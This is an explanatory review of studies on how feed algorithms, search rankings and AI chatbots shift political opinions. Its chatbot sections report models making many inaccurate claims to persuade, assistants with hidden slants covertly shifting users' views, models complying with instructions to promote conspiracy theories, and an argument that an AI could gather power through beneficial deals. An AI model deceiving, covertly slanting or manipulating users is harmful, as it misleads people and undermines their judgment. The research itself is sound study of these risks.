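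Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let academics experiment on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved some users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different posts. After three months, their political attitudes and polarization did not differ detectably from those of users who had kept the algorithmic feed. In other experiments in the project, removing reshared posts or showing people less from sources that shared their politics did not detectably change political attitudes either.

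These experiments could only switch the algorithm off, because ranked feeds were the default. Suppose that years of ranking had moved users' opinions by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and that three more months would move them by another 0.2. Random assignment puts people with the same past exposure in both groups, so both groups start with the 5 points. If those points don't fade during the study, the researchers compare 5.2 with 5.0, a difference that is probably too small to detect. They would correctly conclude that turning off the algorithm does almost nothing, but they couldn't infer from this that the algorithm had never affected opinions.

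The argument shows only that earlier effects are possible. Someone who already believes that feeds polarize people could use it to dismiss any null result, so it needs support from experiments that switch an algorithm on, and so far that evidence comes mainly from X. Experiments in which people stop using Facebook give it a little support, since leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Leaving reduced political polarization in 2018 and appeared to reduce support for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But leaving also removes friends, groups and everything else on Facebook, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking.

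Differences between the platforms may also explain the differing results. The chronological feed contained more political content than the algorithmic one on Facebook and Instagram but less on X, so there is no particular reason to expect switching off the algorithm to have the same effect across them. Both studies measured the effect of switching it off on partisanship and affective polarization, and neither detected one.

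If Gauthier and colleagues are right that a feed's algorithm influences which accounts people follow, a legal right to a feed that doesn't use profiling would do little for users who already follow accounts because of the algorithm.

### Filter bubbles

Most of the evidence does not support the simple version of the filter bubble, the best-known worry about ranking. In this version, people click on what they agree with, so the algorithm shows them more of it, until they hardly see anything else. The writer Eli Pariser popularized the term in 2011. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations that found little sign of filter bubbles.

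X's formula counts reactions rather than agreement, and people often reply to posts because they disagree. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that found the feed favors posts that clash with users' values, possibly because users argue with them. In the 2023 experiment, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. Both feeds were still very one-sided, but most of the imbalance was already there in the chronological feed, so it came from whom the Democrats followed rather than from the ranking. Activists were an exception, since the algorithm gave a bigger boost to those on the user's own side.

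People can also ignore what a system recommends. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) used a simulation to investigate why audits find that recommenders favor extreme content, while studies of real users find that recommendations aren't what leads people to it. In the simulation, a user who followed every recommendation ended up at niche, extreme material. But most users had little interest in this material and ignored it, so the system could learn to recommend it less. Audits that use automated accounts to click on everything may therefore overstate how often recommendations lead real people to extreme content.

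There is better evidence for a subtler worry, that the reactions of people with extreme views can change what moderates read. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where participants clicked on one article in a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, similar to liking or sharing it. Each click raised the article's position for later visitors. To reward engagement, one version of the site gave a highlighted click 101 times the value of a plain one, and it also kept separate rankings for left, center and right. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so their favorite articles rose to the top of the list for moderates on the same side, who then clicked on them more. People using this version read more extreme and more polarized news than people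 using a version with neither feature.

Moderates here don't need to seek out extreme articles themselves, because a keen minority already does. But the researchers measured what people read, not what they believed afterwards. A reward of 101 to 1 is also probably harsher than a real platform would use. The experiment changed the reward and the personalization together, so only the simulations can separate their effects.

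One of the 2020 Facebook experiments found that like-minded posts were common, but that reducing them had no measurable effect on polarization. Garcia (2023), commenting on the results in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, said they showed the limits of trying to depolarize people by adjusting the feed.

### Changing which posts rise

Those experiments may have adjusted the wrong thing, since posts from someone's own side can range from a calm explanation of a tax bill to an accusation that the other party are traitors. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostile posts directly. This experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, didn't need X's permission either, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and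 reordered it before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study, with the reordering active for the last seven days. In one experiment the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other it added hostile posts, raising the number by 23%. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise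 in American polarization.

Both estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the warming, 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, barely excludes zero. But the two experiments found opposite effects, as expected if hostile posts are the cause, and about three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect from the extension. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards. Hostile posts were no more engaging than other political posts, so reducing them had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

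In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last. They ran a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve society, then tested the three winners and two algorithms of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two algorithms moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fourth added posts that broke political stereotypes, for example a liberal taking a typically conservative position, and the fifth added reliable news.

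Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it typically widens in two and a half years. Part of the change came from participants feeling cooler toward their own party. Only two algorithms had statistically significant effects by themselves: the one that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that combined bridging with less outrage (0.042 SD). The researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

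These effects are small, and the overall effect only just reached statistical significance. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people mostly use social media on their phones, so the full effect of changing the ranking may be larger. An index of good experiences on social media fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the algorithms that added news and broke stereotypes. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32, which suggests that X's own ranking was not already the best possible at holding people's attention.

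Both studies show that the choice of ranking formula matters. They give less support to the claim that existing feeds have made Americans more polarized, because they used the platforms' normal ranking as the comparison. An algorithm designed to reduce hostility could succeed even if the normal feed had never increased it.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking changes what people post. When researchers reorder the feeds of a few thousand users, everyone else still writes for the platform's usual algorithm. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that people learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what is available to read. A politician who finds that insults get ten times the audience may write more of them, and people on a chronological feed will see those too. If this happens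 on a large scale, comparing users on different feeds will miss it, because it affects both groups.

### Search results

The order of search results should affect opinions more than the order of a feed, because someone who searches for a candidate's name wants information and may know little. In experiments in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters search results arranged to favor one candidate. *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) summarizes their finding as a shift in voting preferences of 20% or more. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect.

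That is much larger than the 0.7 percentage points that Coppock and colleagues measured for campaign ads. *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results* (Bonart and Schaer, 2018) mentions criticism that the effect sizes are exaggerated. Outside an experiment, an undecided voter also watches television, talks to friends and sees the other candidate's advertisements, so the result is best read as how far a biased list can move people who have little other information. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites Epstein's own follow-ups, which include a close replication and work suggesting that repeated exposure to similar bias produces increasingly large shifts.

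The order of search results seems to affect opinions mainly by influencing which articles people open, with the persuasion then coming from the articles, nearly all of which other people wrote. In a later test, reported in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), American participants stated an opinion, used a search engine that put up to ten results in either a very one-sided or a balanced order, and stated their opinion again. The bias of the list helped predict how far opinions moved, but only when participants clicked through to an article. This fits *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), which found that a result's rank affected what people chose to read more than their familiarity with the news outlet did. But participants in the 2024 test chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more open to changing their minds.

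## Conversation: how chatbots change minds by argument

A chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer objections to them, whereas search results usually change minds through articles that other people wrote.

Most research on persuasion by chatbots uses the same basic experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a few statements about an issue, such as rent caps, on a 0–100 scale. They then chat with an AI model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statements again. The effect is the difference in points between their average final rating and that of a control group that talked about something else, after adjusting for first ratings.

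The largest study of this kind, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect lasted a month.

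### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The 2025 experiments varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user, so the gains can be compared:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
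| The same method with companies' own finished models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same training in conversation. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size did not predict persuasiveness well. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest both are much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in their later training. That difference in training had a larger effect than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

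The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Models trained to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations were no more persuasive than before. The researchers then trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

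Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That may be too strong, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o and its training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone copying the method would need that model and data, or substitutes for them.

Persuasiveness also depended on which of eight instructions the researchers gave the model. These included telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views at length before arguing. The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction. Human canvassers have had lasting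 success with deep canvassing, so techniques that work for people don't necessarily work for a chatbot.

### Dense claims and their accuracy

To find out why facts helped, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. On average, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

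These figures don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. An instruction to use more facts probably also changes a reply's length and tone. The correlation between the number of claims and the success of each instruction is also uncertain, estimated at 0.76 with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

The extra claims were often less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims rated that way fell from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 13 points lower. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. They made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared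 with an average of 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. For a given total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. Telling a Llama model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades people.

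### Debaters, canvassers and donations

If information persuades people, a chatbot should have an advantage over any human who has to type. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2026 experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters from world championships, who chose their issues, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. They also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and received the topics a week early. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. AI was more persuasive than every human group, and no individual human persuader did better than it.

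The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length. This suggests that the lead came from arguing more, rather than from choosing better arguments or putting them more cleverly.

The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the study found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

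Hackenburg and colleagues also checked other explanations for the AI's advantage. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had linked an earlier AI advantage partly to emphatic wording, but in the 2026 experiments the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. When the humans mainly used stories, shared values or listening, they were about as persuasive as when they mainly used information, so relying on personal warmth instead of facts does not explain why they were less persuasive than the AI.

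The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from writing more. But the debaters matched it only after coaching that showed them what the AI would have written, so they may have succeeded partly by borrowing its arguments. Being as persuasive per word as coached champions is also a high standard, and few people who want to persuade the public can hire champions.

The canvassers' second contest was to raise money for Save the Children. The researchers chose this charity because the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI persuaded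 somewhat more people to give, but most of its lead came from larger gifts.

This was real behavior, which matters because earlier work on political action had found that the conversations with the most information weren't the best at getting people to act. The stakes were very low, though, and the money was a bonus that participants had only just earned. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The canvassers were also limited to text, and the software stopped them from pasting prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues point to recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but those studies weren't about fundraising.

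Older comparisons show much less of an advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The two were about equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 SD in AI's favor (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

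Better models probably explain some of the change since then. The format may explain more of it, because seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message. AI's speed matters little in that format, since a person writing a few hundred words doesn't have to keep up with a machine. After adjusting for the model and the topic, Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did better against people in conversation than in single messages. But they estimated the effects of several factors from only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns. Their finding of parity is best read as describing older models, mostly writing short texts.

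### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than policy opinions, which are often weakly held. Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by needs such as control or belonging, which facts wouldn't satisfy. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never met good enough counterevidence. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave may never have heard that it hung from a horizontal rod. A language model can try to answer each believer's particular reasons, which few people know enough to do.

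Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in a short statement, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true. They then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which argued against the theory, while a control group discussed something neutral. In the two original experiments, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control groups. In the first, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The change hadn't faded detectably after two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

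The paper later needed correcting. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the published analysis hadn't applied the participant screening rules as the article described. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

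Replications give better reason for confidence than the correction does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the conversations with 2,193 new participants and changed one feature at a time to see which mattered. The first of their two experiments gave these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
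| AI told to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. Without facts, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks, but these had little effect. The instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

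Halving the AI's word count did not detectably weaken its effect here, whereas restricting it in the contest with the debaters erased its lead. The two results are compatible. The shorter conversations still contained about 18 claims, compared with 26 in the original version, while the restricted AI dropped from 37 claims to 12 and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the 2026 analysis assumed, a drop from 26 to 18 should reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. For conspiracy theories, having the right piece of evidence may also matter more than having a lot of it.

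In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. A single message answering the participant's stated reasons kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Similarly, on political issues, static messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. In both cases, most of the persuasion came from the content and less from the back-and-forth.

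The AI also didn't need its reputation for neutrality to change people's minds. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A separate Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. However, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, and a chatbot that people think is politically biased persuades them less, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

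Researchers have since extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories, in work published by the ADL, a US organization that fights antisemitism. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied it to theories about events that were still developing.

### What personal information adds

Many fears about AI persuasion concern personalization. A system that knows someone's age, politics and worries might find an argument that person can't resist. Francesco Salvi and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in 2025. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes the experiment, in which participants debated either a person or GPT-4 online, and some debaters received their opponent's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. eWeek's *'Fascinating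 and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* reports that GPT-4 did better in 64% of debates and that tailoring its arguments made it 81% more likely to shift opinions.

Both figures compare a GPT-4 that had personal information with human opponents, so they don't isolate the effect of the information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured that effect by comparing the same model with and without personal information. They tested three methods of personalization. The simplest gave the model the user's first rating and written reasons. The other two also used nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI, to train the model or to choose its replies. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, about 5% of the typical effect, and never more than 1 point.

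Results for donation appeals are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a system that misjudges someone may do worse than if it hadn't personalized the message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments that gave a chatbot a more emotional style or a distinct personality. This changed users' trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

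The gains from personalization are probably small because people tell the chatbot what they think during the conversation. If the voter in the rent-cap example says that her rent has doubled, the model can respond to that without knowing her age or party. The conspiracy conversations relied heavily on this kind of tailoring, since the AI started from each believer's own evidence. But *Just the Facts* included no version in which the AI ignored that evidence, so it doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed. The case against personalization is strongest for adding demographic details to a conversation and weaker for one-way messages, where the sender has no other way to learn what the reader cares about.

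### True reasons and false ones

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most persuasion relies on facts rather than on playing on people's fears. On this account, the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in her interest and show her true evidence that it is. An AI that could find such actions better than any human would be extremely persuasive without deceiving anyone.

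Some of the evidence supports this. The original conspiracy conversations worked with almost entirely true claims, and telling a model to lie didn't make it more persuasive about politics. But the experiments also suggest that claims that look factual persuade people whether or not they are true. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, rational persuasion needs relevant facts and sound reasons, so a set of claims that is 30% false doesn't qualify.

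In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans, each unsure about some conspiracy theory, and told a model to argue either for the theory or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. Truth did have some advantage in producing large shifts, since 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

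Then the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it failed to do so, often arguing against it instead. Of four newer models tested without the accuracy instruction, only GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

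Accurate claims still misled some people. A model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, as people who write conspiracy theories often do, so checking each sentence would find no errors. Corrections worked well, at least when they came immediately. After a second conversation in which the AI disclosed the deception and rebutted its false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

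Binder's argument is more convincing for actions than for opinions. His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who gained power in the US Senate partly by arranging swaps of committee seats. A senator who accepted a swap soon knew whether he liked his new seat, so Johnson had a reason to offer good ones. If a chatbot talks someone out of supporting rent caps, that person will probably never find out whether its figures were right. Without that feedback, true reasons have much less of an advantage over false ones, and the accuracy of the chatbot's argument depends mostly on whoever built and instructed the model.

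Binder points out that even honest persuasion could be dangerous. Each senator gained from dealing with Johnson, including many who disliked and distrusted him, and together those deals made him very powerful. An AI system that found good deals for millions of people could gain power in the same way, because anyone who refused would give up the benefit and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting.

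## Answers and writing suggestions: influence during ordinary help

Most people who open a chatbot want to know what something means or get help with an email. Even then, the assistant can affect their opinions, because no answer can include everything true about a subject. If the voter in the rent-cap example asks what rent caps do, one accurate answer might begin with tenants who stayed in their homes, and another with apartments that developers decided not to build. Neither answer argues for anything, but they could easily leave her with different views.

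### Facts, framing and sources

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written summaries of history influence readers' opinions. They used two events in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the founding of ethnic studies departments. According to *AI biases can influence people’s perception of history* (2026), 1,912 participants read summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to lean liberal in some summaries and conservative in others, and gave no such instruction for the rest. Even the summaries written without that instruction shifted readers' opinions on related present-day issues.

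In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the sociologist Daniel Karell calls the effects "modest" but suggests that they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Only an experiment with repeated use could confirm that. The comparison was with Wikipedia, which also has to choose its facts, so the result doesn't show how far either summary was from neutral.

Some people follow an AI system's answer even when it comes with no supporting facts. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI algorithm's answer and could change their own. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. The algorithm was biased, and participants knew only that it had been trained for the task. Changing their answers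 would be reasonable if the algorithm were better at the task than they were.

Assistants that search the web also choose which sources the reader sees. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of a May 2026 audit by Mowafak Allaham, who put 712 real questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 16% of the sources the assistants cited were AI-generated. The audit didn't measure whether the choice of sources changed anyone's opinion.

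### Politically slanted assistants

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans either a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, or one with no slant. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They mostly used it like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

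Their views still moved toward the chatbot's slant, sometimes against their own party's position. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favorable than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less favorable. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already moved both parties to the left. As in the history experiment, a model shifted opinions without being instructed to lean one way.

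In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, then revised it after getting the chatbot's feedback. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

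To see how the chatbots had influenced participants, Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the budget conversations. All three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. This suggests that emphasis contributed to the effect, but the experiment didn't vary emphasis by itself. Almost half the participants in the budget task asked the chatbot what it thought, so some of the effect probably came from ordinary advice.

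Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterwards, but Velez and colleagues have some evidence that such effects can last. In a side experiment before their main test of covert persuasion, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to be balanced or to present social media more favorably. The favorable version made opinions 0.17 SD more positive, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

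### Suggestions while writing

Writing assistants can influence people more indirectly, by supplying words for them to use as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words with the tab key.

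The suggestions came from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. Giving the instruction once at the start wasn't enough, because the model would switch sides when a writer argued strongly for the other view, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% took the intended side.

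Compared with people who wrote without help, writers using the favorable model were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those using the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The models also shifted writers' own opinions, by 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable model and 0.19 for the critical one. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favorable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

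People who finished fastest were the most affected, so part of the effect on the posts came from accepting suggestions to save time. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect still appeared in posts that took four to six minutes to write. The control group had no assistant, so differences from that group could partly reflect merely having one. However, the two models moved opinions in opposite directions, so the slant must have mattered. Ordinary writing tools are less one-sided than these models, and their effects are probably smaller.

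Most people did not notice the slant. The model's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and suggestions in favor of testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Showing another group the AI's arguments as a list before they started writing had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift, although nobody has compared the assistant with a human co-writer who has the same opinions.

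Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This result is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so the 30% were probably more opposed to testing than average. If so, the comparison may understate the effect on them.

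The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured each participant's opinion weeks earlier. Opinions again moved toward the AI's position, while the control group's didn't move. Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted.

### How suggestions affect writers

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments can't distinguish between these.

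For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. The AI's suggestions tended to appear just when someone had paused to think. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen, which took less effort than working out what they thought about social media. Many accepted anything they didn't disagree with and then added examples from their own lives. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Even people who rejected suggestions sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

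Bhat and colleagues then analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that a topic such as addiction or loneliness appeared in a post were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves. These figures probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because its suggestions continued whatever the writer had started, so someone who had begun a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. People with the critical model wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying, while people with the favorable one wrote more about keeping in touch.

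People took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only 7.5% sooner, because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

Mor Naaman, who worked on all these co-writing studies, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether one considers how people handled each suggestion or which suggestions they were shown. The people interviewed judged each sentence and felt in control because they could delete anything, but they couldn't judge the selection because they never saw what a different model would have suggested.

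### Whether warnings help

In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinions. Of the people who used Fisher's slanted chatbots, 54% recognized the bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. This comparison is weak because the sample was small and noticing the bias wasn't randomly assigned.

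Warnings have worked better against a chatbot that argues openly. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as the benefits of rent control. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds. Telling participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their own party made the conversation up to 28% less persuasive. A warning that mentioned bias without naming a side had a smaller effect.

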